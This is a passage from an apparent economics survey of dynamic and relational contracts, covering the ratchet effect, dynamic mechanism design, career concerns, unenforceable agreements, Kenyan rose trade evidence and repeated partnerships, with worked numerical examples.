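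Laffont and Tirole study a regulator and a firm whose efficiency can take any value in a range. The regulator sees the project's cost, which depends on the firm's efficiency and its hidden effort. Full separation fails here for any positive $\delta$. Suppose each firm's first-period cost revealed its efficiency exactly, and let $g$ be the change in a firm's first-period payoff, per unit of efficiency, from imitating a slightly less efficient firm.

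- Imitating the less efficient firm also brings a second-period rent worth $\delta$ per unit. To prevent it, the regulator needs $g+\delta\le 0$.
- Imitating a slightly more efficient firm changes the first-period payoff by $-g$. The firm can then quit, which costs it nothing, because a firm whose efficiency the regulator knows earns no rent anyway. To prevent this, the regulator needs $g\ge 0$.

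The two conditions cannot both hold, so some firms must choose the same cost. Even sorting firms into a few groups is difficult. If the disutility of effort $e$ is $\alpha e^2/2$, the costs of any two groups must differ by at least $\delta/\alpha$. Efficient effort is $1/\alpha$, so with $\delta=0.9$, ten groups would need costs that span about eight times the efficient effort. When firms differ only slightly, the best simple scheme sets the same first-period cost target for all of them. The most efficient firms then work less than in the first best, and the least efficient work more.

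With several agents, the prospect of losing information can keep the principal honest. In Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei (2024), *Turning the Ratchet*, all agents can see when the principal changes the terms for one who has revealed a low cost, and after a broken promise no one reveals anything more. When everyone is patient enough, the agents either reveal nothing or all reveal their information, one after another. An agent gets strong incentives when it first reveals its information, and the reward then fades.

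### How far today's information reaches

Laffont and Tirole's regulator would avoid the ratchet effect by committing to use the same scheme in both periods, whatever the first period reveals. If the agent's private information changes over time, the best plan under commitment is more complicated. Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014) show in *Dynamic Mechanism Design* that it depends on the impulse response, which measures how much a small change in the agent's initial information changes their later information, holding later shocks fixed.

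Pavan, in a survey also titled *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, illustrates this with a seller and a buyer. In period $t$ the principal sells $q_t$ units, at a production cost of $q_t^2/2$, to a buyer who values each unit at $\theta_t$. The buyer knows $\theta_1$ before signing, and later values follow

$$\theta_t=\gamma\,\theta_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is a fresh shock. The impulse response is $\gamma^{t-1}$, so the link to the first value decays geometrically if $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1.

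The efficient quantity is $\theta_t$, but the principal sells less to reduce the buyer's rent. Suppose the principal offers one more unit in period $t$ to buyers who started at $\theta_1$. A buyer who started slightly higher, by an amount $d$, could pretend to have started at $\theta_1$ and would value the extra unit at $\gamma^{t-1}d$ more. To prevent this, the principal has to leave more rent to everyone who started above $\theta_1$. Weighing this rent against the gain from trade gives

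$$q_t=\theta_t-\frac{1-F(\theta_1)}{f(\theta_1)}\,\gamma^{t-1},$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $1-F(\theta_1)$ is the share of buyers who started above $\theta_1$, and $f(\theta_1)$ is the density of buyers at $\theta_1$.

For example, suppose first values are spread evenly between 1 and 2. For a buyer whose first value is 1.4, the quantity, as long as it stays positive, falls short of the efficient level by the following amounts.

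| $\gamma$ | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The size of the later shocks does not affect the shortfall. With $\gamma=1$, the correlation between the first value and the current one weakens as shocks accumulate, but the shortfall stays at 0.6. The buyer does not know the later shocks when signing, so the principal can charge in advance for what that information is expected to be worth. The buyer earns a rent only on what the first value reveals about later ones.

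The shortfall does not always shrink steadily. Pavan and colleagues give an example in which a small difference between two buyers' values can widen from one period to the next, and the shortfall then grows.

Their formula comes from a first-order approach, which considers only small lies about the first value. It can fail when values usually stay the same but are occasionally redrawn. Suppose first values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a buyer starts at 0.7. If the value hasn't changed, it still fully reflects the first one, and the formula gives a quantity of $0.7-0.3=0.4$. If the buyer has drawn a new value of 0.69, the first value no longer matters, and the quantity is 0.69. No prices can make the buyer report honestly in both cases, because the buyer would get less with the higher value.

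### The threat-keeping constraint

The principal can summarise the past with a single promised utility when luck is independent over time, but needs more than one number when private information lasts. *Life-Cycle Taxation with Persistent Shocks* (Boerma, 2021) works through the case of an insurer and a worker whose productivity only the worker knows.

Suppose a productive worker has a 0.8 chance of being productive next period, while an unproductive worker's chance is 0.3. The insurer owes 5 units of utility next period to a worker who reports low productivity today. It could provide 5 whatever happens, or 6.4 if the worker turns out productive and 4.4 otherwise. Both plans are worth 5 to a worker who reports low productivity honestly. But a productive worker who lied would value the second plan at $0.8\times6.4+0.2\times4.4=6$, so the second plan makes lying more attractive.

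*A Recursive Formulation for Repeated Agency with History Dependence* (Phelan and Fernandes, 1999) handles this by adding a threat-keeping constraint. In the example, the insurer tracks both the 5 it owes an honest worker and a "threat", the most that a worker who lied may expect from the same plan. Next period's terms must be consistent with both numbers.

A lower threat deters lying but distorts later work. The liar's advantage is the utility gap between the two outcomes times 0.5, the difference between the two chances of being productive, so the insurer has to narrow the gap to lower the threat. But productive workers can always imitate unproductive ones and produce the same output with less effort. To keep them honest with a narrower gap, the insurer has to ask unproductive workers for less output. This is the same kind of shortfall as in the seller's problem, with the difference in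 chances in place of the impulse response.

If a liar and an honest worker had the same chance of being productive next period, they would place the same value on any given plan, and the threat constraint would be redundant. With many levels of productivity, the insurer could need a threat for every possible lie. Boerma tracks only one threat, assuming that workers are only tempted to understate their productivity by one level.

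### Working for a reputation

At the start of a career, both the worker and the employer may be unsure how able the worker is. In *Managerial Incentive Problems*, Holmstrom (1999) shows that learning about ability can motivate effort even without performance pay. In the model, output is ability plus effort plus noise. Employers compete for the manager and pay, in advance, a wage equal to expected output. The manager works because higher output makes employers think the manager is more able, which raises later wages.

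Suppose ability never changes, and employers are initially as uncertain about ability as about the noise in a single period's output. One extra unit of output in period 1 then raises the wage by 1/2 in period 2, 1/3 in period 3, and so on, as each result becomes a smaller part of the record. If the disutility of effort $a$ is $a^2/2$, the manager's effort in period $t$ equals the discounted sum of these gains,

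$$a_t=\sum_{s=t+1}^{\infty}\frac{\delta^{\,s-t}}{s}.$$

Efficient effort is 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the manager works too hard early in the career and too little later.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 1.56 | 1.23 | 1.04 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.32 |

Employers know how much extra effort a manager at each stage will make, and they subtract it when they judge ability. The manager still has to make this effort, because anyone who worked less would look less able.

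The economist Eugene Fama had argued that concern for reputation would often solve the moral hazard problem without explicit contracts. Holmstrom finds that this requires narrow conditions. If ability is fixed, effort fades to zero because employers eventually know the manager's ability. If ability keeps changing, employers always have more to learn. In the example, if the random changes in ability each period have half the variance of the noise, effort stays at 0.82. This is lower than initial effort with fixed ability, because today's evidence soon goes out of date. Effort is fully efficient in this version only if the manager does not discount the future.

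Laffont and Tirole note that Holmstrom's manager tries to look able, while the firm in their own model may try to look inefficient. Other employers bid for Holmstrom's manager, so a better reputation raises the wage. The firm faces only one regulator and has the same outside option whatever it reveals, so looking efficient only brings tougher terms.

### Pay near retirement

Gibbons and Murphy use career concerns to explain why executives' pay responds more to performance near retirement, but the pattern is uncertain. Garrett and Pavan (2014), in *Dynamic Managerial Compensation*, list two later studies that also find that pay becomes more sensitive to performance with tenure, and two other studies that find the opposite. Their own model can produce either result. In it, managers privately know their productivity when they join, and it then changes over time.

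The firm asks for less effort early on, to limit the rent of managers who start out highly productive. If the effect of initial productivity fades and managers are risk-neutral, incentives therefore strengthen with tenure. But managers face more uncertainty about their productivity in distant years, so if they are risk-averse, strong incentives are more expensive later. When changes in productivity are permanent, incentives weaken over time for any degree of risk aversion. Garrett and Pavan also predict that, among risk-neutral managers, incentives strengthen most for those who start out less productive. They knew of no test of this in 2014.

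### Misleading the principal about the job

The uncertainty may also be about the job, as when a firm installs new equipment and nobody knows how much workers can produce with it. In *The Curse of Long Horizons*, Bhaskar and Mailath (2016) study a principal who signs one-period contracts and learns about the job from the results. If an agent secretly idles and fails, the principal concludes that the job is harder than it is and offers more generous terms next time.

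In the running example with the risk-averse agent, suppose the job is equally likely to be easy or hard. Effort raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 if the job is easy and from 0.3 to 0.7 if it is hard. The average chance is still 0.8 with effort and 0.4 without, so in a single period the utilities of the wages for success and failure must still differ by 2.5.

1. In a two-period relationship, suppose the agent idles first and fails. The principal, who expected effort, now thinks the job has a 0.25 chance of being easy. The agent knows that idling contributed to the failure and puts the chance at 0.42.
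2. The principal sets second-period pay so that an agent who shares this pessimism gets just the outside utility. The agent who idled is more optimistic and expects 0.083 more than that.
3. If the agent idles and succeeds anyway, the principal is still slightly too pessimistic, and the agent expects 0.031 more.
4. On average, idling is therefore worth an extra 0.0625, on top of the 1 unit of effort saved. The first-period gap has to rise from 2.5 to 2.66.

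The required gap keeps growing as the relationship gets longer, even though both parties eventually learn how hard the job is.

| Periods in the relationship | First-period utility gap | First-period cost of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.66 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 2.81 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 2.44 |
| 20 | 5.47 | 4.79 |

The gap keeps growing because later contracts also need stronger incentives to deter idling. Stronger incentives increase what an agent gains from knowing that success is likelier than the principal thinks, which makes misleading the principal in the first period more valuable. In this example, each extra period adds 0.0625 to the gain from idling. Bhaskar and Mailath prove, under a condition on how results depend on effort and difficulty, that the cost of inducing effort grows at least in proportion to the time remaining. In several of the cases they study, it is therefore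 never best to ask for effort in every period of a very long relationship.

### When failure could mean a bad idea or a hard problem

In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) considers an inventor who can pursue existing approaches or pay to come up with new ones. Some approaches are flawed and can never succeed, and even a sound approach takes longer if the problem is hard. Suppose half of all approaches are sound, and a sound one succeeds within a month with probability 0.9 if the problem is easy and 0.2 if it is hard. After a month of failure, the chance that the approach is sound falls to 0.09 if the problem is easy, but to 0.44 if it is hard.

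When further approaches fail, the inventor begins to suspect that the problem is hard, and an approach abandoned earlier looks more promising again. The best plan therefore alternates between new approaches and old ones. If the inventor knew the difficulty from the start, returning to an abandoned approach would never be worthwhile.

Wu then adds an investor who can give the inventor a share of the value of success and change that share over time. Both want success as soon as possible, but the inventor gets only part of the gain from a new approach, and so stays with old ones for too long. When there is no learning about difficulty, the investor gives the inventor a large share at first and then reduces it. A new approach tried early can still succeed later, so the investor gains most from encouraging exploration at the start. By contrast, in models where the agent chooses only whether to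 work, the principal tends to do better by deferring the reward.

Learning about difficulty has the opposite effect. As failures make both parties more pessimistic, the investor will give up a larger share to keep the inventor exploring. The inventor's best share can therefore rise at some times and fall at others, and the contract may reward early failure.

### Agents who learn from past payoffs

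All these agents understand the contract and look ahead. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh and co-authors, 2024) instead considers an agent who follows a no-regret learning rule, which over a long period earns on average almost as much as the best single action would have earned in hindsight. Many such rules mostly choose the action that would have paid best so far. When work ends in either success or failure, the principal's best plan against an agent of this kind is to offer a fixed share of the value of success for a time and then cut it to zero.

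For example, suppose a success is worth 3.6 to the principal, and the agent has three possible actions.

| Action | Chance of success | Cost to the agent | Smallest constant bonus that induces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate effort | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| High effort | 0.75 | 1 | 2 |

With a constant bonus, the principal does best by paying 1 per success, which gets moderate effort and an average profit of 1.3. Paying 2 would get high effort but an average profit of only 1.2.

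Suppose instead that the principal pays 2 per success for the first half of the relationship and nothing afterwards. The agent chooses high effort in the first half. After the cut, the average bonus to date falls from 2 but stays above 1 until the end. Moderate effort therefore has the best record throughout the second half, and the agent supplies it without pay. The principal earns 1.2 per period in the first half and 1.8 in the second, an average of 1.5.

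Under this plan the agent earns 0.5 per period in the first half and loses 0.5 per period in the second, so it averages zero, the same as under the constant bonus of 1. The principal's extra profit comes from the additional output under high effort. Guruganesh and co-authors find that in some cases both parties gain.

An agent who looked ahead would stop working as soon as the bonus ended. The principal also needs to know how long the relationship will last. If it ended at the halfway point, the principal would have earned only 1.2 per period, less than with the constant bonus.

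## Contracts that no court can enforce

A bonus motivates the agent only if the agent expects to receive it. A court can make the principal pay only if it can verify the agent's performance, which is often obvious to the people involved but hard to prove to anyone else. In that case, the parties have to rely on a relational contract, an agreement they keep only because breaking it would forfeit the future benefits of the relationship.

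*Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment* (MacLeod and Malcomson, 1989) describes every such agreement that can work between a firm and a worker. In its model, a court can verify only payments and whether the worker has the job. Both parties are risk-neutral and see the worker's performance exactly. *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003) extends the analysis to hidden effort and to costs that only the agent knows.

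### Moving rewards into today's bonus

Suppose the principal pays a fixed wage, which a court enforces, and promises a result-based bonus, which no court enforces. The principal could also reward good results with better terms later. Levin shows that risk-neutral parties lose nothing if the principal pays the whole reward immediately.

Let $b_x$ be the bonus after result $x$, and let $U_x$ be the agent's total discounted payoff from next period on. The parties can replace this bonus with

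$$b'_x=b_x+\delta\,(U_x-U)$$

and give the agent the same future payoff $U$ after every result. The agent's total reward, $b'_x+\delta U$, is what it was before, so the agent works as hard. After a good result the principal pays more today but expects that much more profit later, and is therefore just as willing to pay. The parties also have no need to punish a bad result by cooperating less, since a lower payment hurts the agent equally and wastes nothing. They can use the best available terms in every period, whatever the history.

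The argument needs risk neutrality. A risk-averse agent would rather have the reward spread over many dates, as in Rogerson's model.

### The limit on bonuses

The principal pays a promised bonus only if it is no larger than the discounted gain from continuing the relationship. The agreement may also require the agent to pay the principal after a bad result, which counts as a negative bonus, and the agent's own gain from continuing limits that payment. Adding the two conditions gives

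$$b_{\max}-b_{\min}\ \le\ \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,(s-\bar s),$$

where $s$ is the parties' joint payoff per period under the agreement and $\bar s$ is their joint payoff per period if they separate. Conversely, if this one condition holds, some fixed wage divides the gain so that both parties keep their promises.

In the running example with a risk-neutral agent, suppose a success is worth 5 and a failure nothing. Effort costs 1 and leads to success with probability 0.8, so the joint payoff is $0.8\times5-1=3$. If the principal and agent separate, the principal gets 2 and the agent gets nothing, so staying together is worth $3-2=1$ per period. Motivating the agent takes a gap of 2.5 between the payments for success and failure. The agreement therefore holds only if the discounted value of staying together in future periods, $\delta/(1-\delta)$, is at least 2.5, which means a discount factor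 $\delta$ of at least 5/7.

At exactly 5/7, these agreements all induce effort:

| Agent's share of the gain | Fixed wage | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | Principal pays 2.5 | No payment |
| Half | 0.75 | Principal pays 1.25 | Agent pays 1.25 |
| All | 2.5 | No payment | Agent pays 2.5 |

MacLeod and Malcomson likewise find that any division of the gain is possible, and that the division determines the form of the contract. An agent without savings could keep only the last agreement in the table, because it is the only one in which the wage covers the repayment.

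They also find that severance pay does not help. A court cannot tell whether a worker quit or was pushed out, so the payment has to be the same in both cases. If the parties separate, severance pay of 1 gives the agent 1 more and the principal 1 less, so $\bar s$ and the limit on bonuses do not change.

Better courts can make cooperation harder to sustain. *Past and Future Developments in the Economics of Relational Contracts* (Fahn, MacLeod and Muehlheusser, 2023) describes work by Baker, Gibbons and Murphy on agreements that combine enforceable and unenforceable terms. Suppose a new performance measure lets the parties earn 2.5 from an enforceable contract alone, but adds nothing to the 3 they earn by cooperating. If they break a promise, they now lose only 0.5 per period, so the discount factor needed to sustain cooperation rises from 5/7 to 5/6.

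Renegotiation could undermine the threat to separate, just as it undermined the threat of idleness in the example with a wage floor. In Levin's solution, the parties keep working together on terms that leave the offender no better off than a separation would. The other party takes the whole gain from continuing and so has no reason to forgive.

MacLeod and Malcomson show that a labour market can have both unemployed workers and unfilled vacancies, because workers and employers who doubt each other's promises do not start relationships that would benefit both. If the parties can renegotiate, either every worker has a job or every vacancy is filled, but beliefs still determine who gets the gain.

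### Two levels of pay

Because the limit applies to the gap between the highest and lowest payments, the parties want as much incentive as possible from a given gap. Suppose the work turns out poor, fair or good with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 if the agent makes an effort, and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 if not. If the principal pays the full bonus for good work and nothing otherwise, effort raises the chance of the bonus by 0.4, and a gap of 2.5 is enough to induce it. If the principal also pays half the bonus for fair work, effort raises the expected payment by only 0.35 of the gap, because fair work is slightly more likely without effort. The gap then has to be 2.86, and the required discount factor rises from 0.71 to 0.74.

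Levin proves that the best contract with hidden effort generally needs only two levels of pay. The principal pays the higher amount after any result that is evidence of effort and the lower amount after any other, regardless of how strong the evidence is. For a risk-averse agent, Holmström's formula would instead set a different wage for each of the three results. If the agent can choose among many levels of effort and the future gain is too small to support the efficient level, the parties agree on a lower one.

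### When only the agent knows the cost

Suppose the agent learns at the start of each period how hard the work will be, and the principal sees only the output. With an enforceable contract, a franchise like the one in the first section would be efficient. But the agent's pay would vary as much as output does, and a relational contract may not allow that much variation.

For example, suppose $e$ units of output cost the agent $e^2/2$ in an easy period and $e^2$ in a hard one. A quarter of periods are easy, and both parties get nothing if they separate. The efficient outputs are 1 in an easy period and 0.5 in a hard one. To produce 0.5 in a hard period, the agent must receive at least 0.25 more than it would after refusing to work. To produce 1 instead of 0.5 in an easy period, it must receive at least another 0.375. The agent must therefore receive at least 0.625 more for producing 1 than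 for refusing to work. The relationship is worth 0.3125 per period on average, so the discount factor must be at least 2/3 to sustain the efficient outputs. If the discount factor is lower, the best agreement is as follows:

| Discount factor | Output in an easy period | Output in a hard period |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 or more | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 1/3 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Output falls whether the work is easy or hard, but it falls more when the work is easy, because high output requires the highest pay. At a discount factor of 1/3, the agent produces the same amount whatever the cost. Levin shows that even the best relational contract can lead to such uniform, inefficient effort.

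The principal may also have private information, such as the cost of raising cash for a bonus in a given month. In a model by Li and Matouschek, summarised by Fahn and colleagues, a firm may skip the bonus when cash is expensive. If skipping had no consequences, the firm would always claim to be short of cash. So after each missed bonus, the worker puts in less effort and the firm owes a larger bonus, until the firm pays and the worker returns to high effort. The terms change over time even though the underlying conditions do not.

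### Evaluations that only the principal sees

So far we have assumed that both parties see the result. If only the principal can judge the work, it can avoid paying the bonus by calling good work bad. To remove this incentive, the contract must leave the principal with the same earnings whatever it reports. The agent must still lose something after a bad report, so the loss has to be money or opportunity that neither party receives. Levin's contract creates this loss by ending a productive relationship.

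In the running example, suppose the principal pays a fixed wage of 2. The principal then earns 2 per period on average if the agent works and 2 if they separate, so it has no reason to lie. The agent gains 1 per period from the job. The agent must lose 2.5 whenever a failure is reported, and a working agent fails one time in five, so the parties lose 0.5 per period on average, which is half the gain from cooperating. The agreement now requires a discount factor of at least 5/6. At 0.9, the principal ends the relationship after a failure with probability 0.56, and the relationship lasts nine periods on average.

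If the principal can hire an equally good newcomer, the job's value passes to the newcomer and the principal still gains nothing by lying. But if newcomers paid for the job, the principal would have a reason to dismiss good workers.

MacLeod showed in 2003 that the loss depends on how closely the agent's opinion of the work matches the principal's. If they always agree, the agent can recognise an unfair report and retaliate, so the principal doesn't make one. If the agent has no independent view, the best contract pays the same after every evaluation except the worst.

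The principal can also reduce the loss by evaluating less often. In Fuchs (2007), *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations*, the best contract for a finite horizon destroys value only after the worst possible sequence of results. Suppose the principal reports to the agent only every $T$ periods and imposes a penalty only if all $T$ results were failures. Idling in one period triples the chance of $T$ failures. To deter idling, this must raise the agent's expected penalty by 1 unit, so an agent who always works faces an expected penalty of 0.5 per review, however long the review. The following figures assume no discounting.

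| Periods between evaluations | Chance that a working agent always fails | Penalty required | Expected loss per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 12.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 62.5 | 0.17 |

The agent must not learn any results until the review ends, because an agent who knew of one success would be safe from the penalty and could stop working hard.

The penalty cannot exceed the value of the job, so longer reviews require more patience. In the example, two-period reviews need a discount factor of about 0.95. Fuchs finds that in relationships without a fixed end, the principal can do best by paying a constant wage above the agent's alternatives and giving no feedback until dismissal. Fuchs also finds that reviews at fixed intervals approach the first best as the discount factor approaches 1.

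### Agents who save

Savings make a risk-averse agent harder to motivate in relational contracts too. In *Relational Contracts*, Dilmé and Garrett (2023) study this problem when the principal sees the agent's effort and neither party can commit to future behaviour. The parties can still sustain the first-best effort if they are patient enough. Otherwise, the outcome depends on whether the principal can see the agent's savings.

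When savings are hidden, the agent's most tempting deviation is to work as agreed until some date while secretly saving more, then stop working and live on the savings. The principal has to make each period's pay large enough to prevent this, and the required pay rises as the agent accumulates earnings.

Suppose, for example, that utility is logarithmic and the agent's initial savings would support consumption of 1 per period forever. Each period's work produces 1 and lowers the agent's utility by 0.5. If the principal pays just enough each period to keep the agent working, pay rises from about 0.5 to about 0.82. Profit falls from about 0.5 to 0.18 per period, so the principal has less and less to lose by withholding pay. The later payments are credible only if the discount factor is at least 0.82.

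With less patience, the principal eventually cannot credibly promise enough pay to maintain effort. Lower effort reduces future profit, which reduces the pay the principal can promise earlier, and so on. Dilmé and Garrett find that effort is constant at first and that both effort and pay eventually decline.

When savings are public, the parties can agree on consumption as well as work. The agent consumes a lot at first and runs down the savings, which makes leaving less attractive and reduces the pay needed to induce effort. Because the principal expects higher profits later, it can credibly promise more pay from the start. Effort and pay rise over time, and the relationship approaches efficiency. The agent grows poorer, as in Thomas and Worrall's insurance model, but here the cause is that neither side can commit.

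### Agreements that plan their own renegotiation

The parties can also sign enforceable contracts that they never intend to carry out in full. In Kostadinov (2021), *Renegotiation of long-term contracts as part of an implicit agreement*, a court can enforce pay based on output but not on effort, although the principal sees both. The parties sign a two-period contract that gives the risk-averse agent reasonable pay in the first period and extremely risky pay in the second. If both behave as agreed, they replace it with a new copy before the risky pay takes effect, and they do the same every period.

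The old contract matters because the agent can keep it by refusing the new one. Suppose the agent has logarithmic utility and the risky terms pay 100 after a success and 0.01 after a failure, where success has probability 0.8. The agent values these terms as much as a sure wage of about 16. Adding a bonus of 10 after a failure raises that equivalent wage to about 63 and costs the principal only 2 on average.

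The agent's gain from refusing an offer therefore depends on whether a bonus would follow, and the parties can make the bonus depend on past behaviour. If the agent has shirked, no bonus would follow, so the agent has to accept a poor offer. If the principal has broken a promise, the agent expects the bonus and can insist on a generous offer.

Kostadinov proves that such contracts can achieve the first best however impatient the parties are, provided the contract can set high enough salaries. When the parties are impatient and effort is costly, neither one-period contracts nor long-term contracts without renegotiation can do this. The result requires that the principal cannot escape the salaries it has agreed to pay. If the principal can shut down the firm, its losses are limited, and the parties generally cannot achieve the first best.

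Watson, Miller and Olsen (2020) also study long-term contracts that the parties renegotiate, but their parties are risk-neutral and bargain explicitly in every period. As Fahn and colleagues explain, the parties in this approach never agree to terms that both could improve on. They can still agree on how they would behave if a future negotiation failed, and that affects what each can demand. Bargaining power then affects efficiency as well as the division of the gain, whereas in MacLeod and Malcomson's and Levin's models it affects only the division. The total surplus rises with the worker's bargaining power. Watson, Miller and Olsen make different assumptions from Kostadinov but also find that the parties can use enforceable contracts with the same terms in every period after the first.

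### Laboratory markets

Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, compared laboratory markets with and without outside enforcement of contracts. With enforcement, most trades were one-off transactions that began with public offers, and traders did not care whom they dealt with. Without it, most trades began with private offers to a chosen partner. Buyers ended relationships after low effort or bad quality, and this threat was a powerful deterrent. Successful long-term partners shared the gains generously and supplied high effort from the beginning.

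Fahn and colleagues describe a related experiment by Altmann and others, in which participants acted as firms and workers. When no one could enforce effort, long relationships with substantial rents emerged. Some workers could not find jobs, and well-paid jobs existed alongside poorly paid ones.

Both the rents and the unemployment fit the theory, but the cooperation is harder to explain. These experiments end after a known number of periods, so purely selfish and rational participants should cheat in the last period, therefore also in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Some participants must care about fairness, or expect that others do.

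### Kenyan roses

In *The Value of Relationships*, Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015) measured relational contracts in the trade between Kenyan rose growers and foreign buyers. Roses spoil quickly, so a buyer can refuse to pay by claiming that they arrived in poor condition, and no court can easily check. Of 74 growers surveyed, only 32 had a written contract with their main buyer, and fewer than a third of those contracts had any clause on volumes, quality or delivery dates.

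Growers can also sell at the Dutch flower auctions, whose prices can be used to measure the temptation to cheat. If a grower delivers $q$ roses at an agreed price $w$ while the auction price is $p$, the buyer can gain $wq$ by not paying, and the grower can gain $(p-w)q$ by selling at the auction instead. These gains sum to $pq$, whatever the agreed price. As in Levin's limit, a relationship that survives must be worth at least $pq$ in the week when $pq$ is highest, which for about 40 percent of relationships was the week of Valentine's Day.

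Macchiavello and Morjaria applied this test to customs records of every Kenyan rose export over four seasons, focusing on 189 active relationships. In the season before the shock described below, the average relationship was worth at least 3.84 times its average weekly revenue.

If the temptation already equals the value of the relationship, an unexpected 10 percent rise in the auction price should cut the amount traded by about 10 percent. The estimated fall was 9.4 percent, which is strong evidence that the amount traded responds to the price. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 2 to 17 percent.

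The data contradict the prediction that terms stay the same over time. As the number of past shipments in a relationship doubled, the relationship's value rose by about 50 percent. Macchiavello and Morjaria attribute this to buyers gradually learning which growers are reliable.

Violence after Kenya's disputed election of December 2007 provided a further test. Growers in the affected regions reported that, on average, half their workers were missing, and none of the growers surveyed had anticipated the disruption. Relative to normal, deliveries in those regions were about 17 percent lower than elsewhere. Growers there delivered most reliably to buyers they had dealt with for a moderate length of time. A model in which buyers learn how reliable a grower is predicts this pattern, but a model based only on enforcement does not. Growers gain most from proving themselves in relationships of moderate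 length, because a new relationship is worth little and a long-standing buyer already trusts the grower.

Such shocks do not directly measure how much a relationship adds. Fahn and colleagues point out that political unrest can also worsen the parties' outside options. If it does, comparing a working relationship with the market during a crisis would overstate the relationship's normal value.

### Newer field studies

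Ksoll, Macchiavello and Morjaria (2021), in *Electoral Violence and Supply Chain Disruptions in Kenya's Floriculture Industry*, found that exporters with direct relationships abroad lost less production and fewer workers during the same violence. Larger firms also lost less. The first result fits the idea that valuable relationships give exporters a reason to keep operating, but firms with direct buyers may already have been better managed.

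Fahn and colleagues summarise a 2021 study of Rwandan coffee by Macchiavello and Morjaria, which found that more competition between the mills that buy and process farmers' coffee reduced the use of relational contracts and made those contracts less productive. A rival mill nearby raises $\bar s$ in the limit on bonuses, because a farmer who breaks a promise to one mill can sell to another.

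## Why repeated partnerships stay inefficient

Partners who share their output have no principal to collect penalties from them after a failure. Holmstrom showed that this alone rules out efficient effort in a single period, even when output doesn't depend on luck.

### Shares that add up to the total

Suppose output is the sum of the partners' efforts, and an effort of $a$ costs a partner $a^2/2$. The efficient effort is 1, where a little more effort would cost as much as it produces. A partner will choose it only if they keep all the extra output they produce, and two partners cannot both do that. If they split the output equally, each keeps half of what they add and chooses an effort of 1/2. Each gets 0.375 after subtracting the cost of effort, instead of the 0.5 that efficient effort would bring. Ten partners who split equally get only 0.095 each, although efficient effort would still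 bring each of them 0.5.

Holmstrom's proof covers every sharing rule, including those with sudden drops in pay. Suppose output should be 2 and comes to 1.99. Either partner could have caused the shortfall by cutting effort by 0.01, which saves about 0.00995. To deter both partners, each share has to fall by at least that much, so total pay has to fall by about 0.02, but there is only 0.01 less to share.

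An outsider can absorb the difference. Suppose each partner gets 0.9 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise, and an outsider takes the rest. If one partner works, the other can work too and earn 0.9 at a cost of 0.5, or shirk and earn nothing, so both work. The outsider collects 0.2, and competition for the position could make the outsider pay the partners that much in advance. Without an outsider, the partners would have to destroy their output after a shortfall, but they would rather share it once it exists. Holmstrom concludes that firms with some separation between owners and workers have an advantage over partnerships.

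The outsider could also collude with one partner, making a secret payment of 1 in return for slightly less work. The outsider would then keep nearly all the output, and the two would gain at the other partner's expense.

Holmstrom's partners are risk-neutral. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that risk-averse partners can punish themselves without destroying any output by using a "massacre" contract. When output is low, one partner chosen at random collects a fine from each of the others. The budget balances, and for some parameters the partners' fear of the lottery is enough to reach the first best.

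### Repetition without discounting

Partners who work together forever and care only about their average payoff can sustain efficient effort in equilibrium without the outsider or the lottery, even though they see only the joint result. Radner (1986) proves this in *Repeated Partnership Games with Imperfect Monitoring and No Discounting*.

For example, partners can adapt Rubinstein's rule for accidental offences and stop cooperating for a while whenever their joint record falls too far short of what efficient effort would produce. They don't need to know who is responsible, because the few mistaken punishments don't affect their long-run average payoffs.

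Once partners discount the future, mistaken punishments reduce efficiency. Radner found that patient parties in the agency problem still come close to efficiency, but in a partnership the loss may not shrink at all as the partners become more patient.

### An example in which patience is not enough

In Radner and colleagues' example, two partners choose efforts $a_1$ and $a_2$. The project succeeds with probability $a_1+a_2$, or with certainty if the sum exceeds 1. A success is worth 1 to each partner, a failure is worth nothing, and an effort of $a$ costs $qa^2$.

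In a single period, each partner works until another unit of effort costs as much as their own share of the gain, which gives an effort of $1/(2q)$ and a payoff of $3/(4q)$. If each also counted the other's share, both would choose $1/q$ and get a payoff of $1/q$. With $q=2.8$, the payoffs are 0.268 and 0.357.

For a repeated game in which both partners always act alike, a short calculation shows how much of this gap they can close. To make a partner choose an effort $a$ above the one-period level, a failure has to cost that partner $2qa-1$ in future payoffs, measured in units of today's payoff. The partners cannot add this amount as a reward for success, because the best equilibrium has nothing better than itself to offer. They can only subtract it after a failure, which happens with probability $1-2a$. Their payoff is therefore at most

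$$\underbrace{2a-qa^2}_{\text{payoff today}}-\underbrace{(1-2a)(2qa-1)}_{\text{expected punishment}}=1-2qa+3qa^2.$$

| Effort of each partner | Chance of success | Payoff before punishments | Future loss needed after a failure | Payoff after expected punishments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 (one-period equilibrium) | 0.36 | 0.268 | 0 | 0.268 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.325 | 0.40 | 0.125 |
| 0.36 (efficient) | 0.71 | 0.357 | 1.00 | 0.071 |
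| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.333 | 1.52 | 0.181 |
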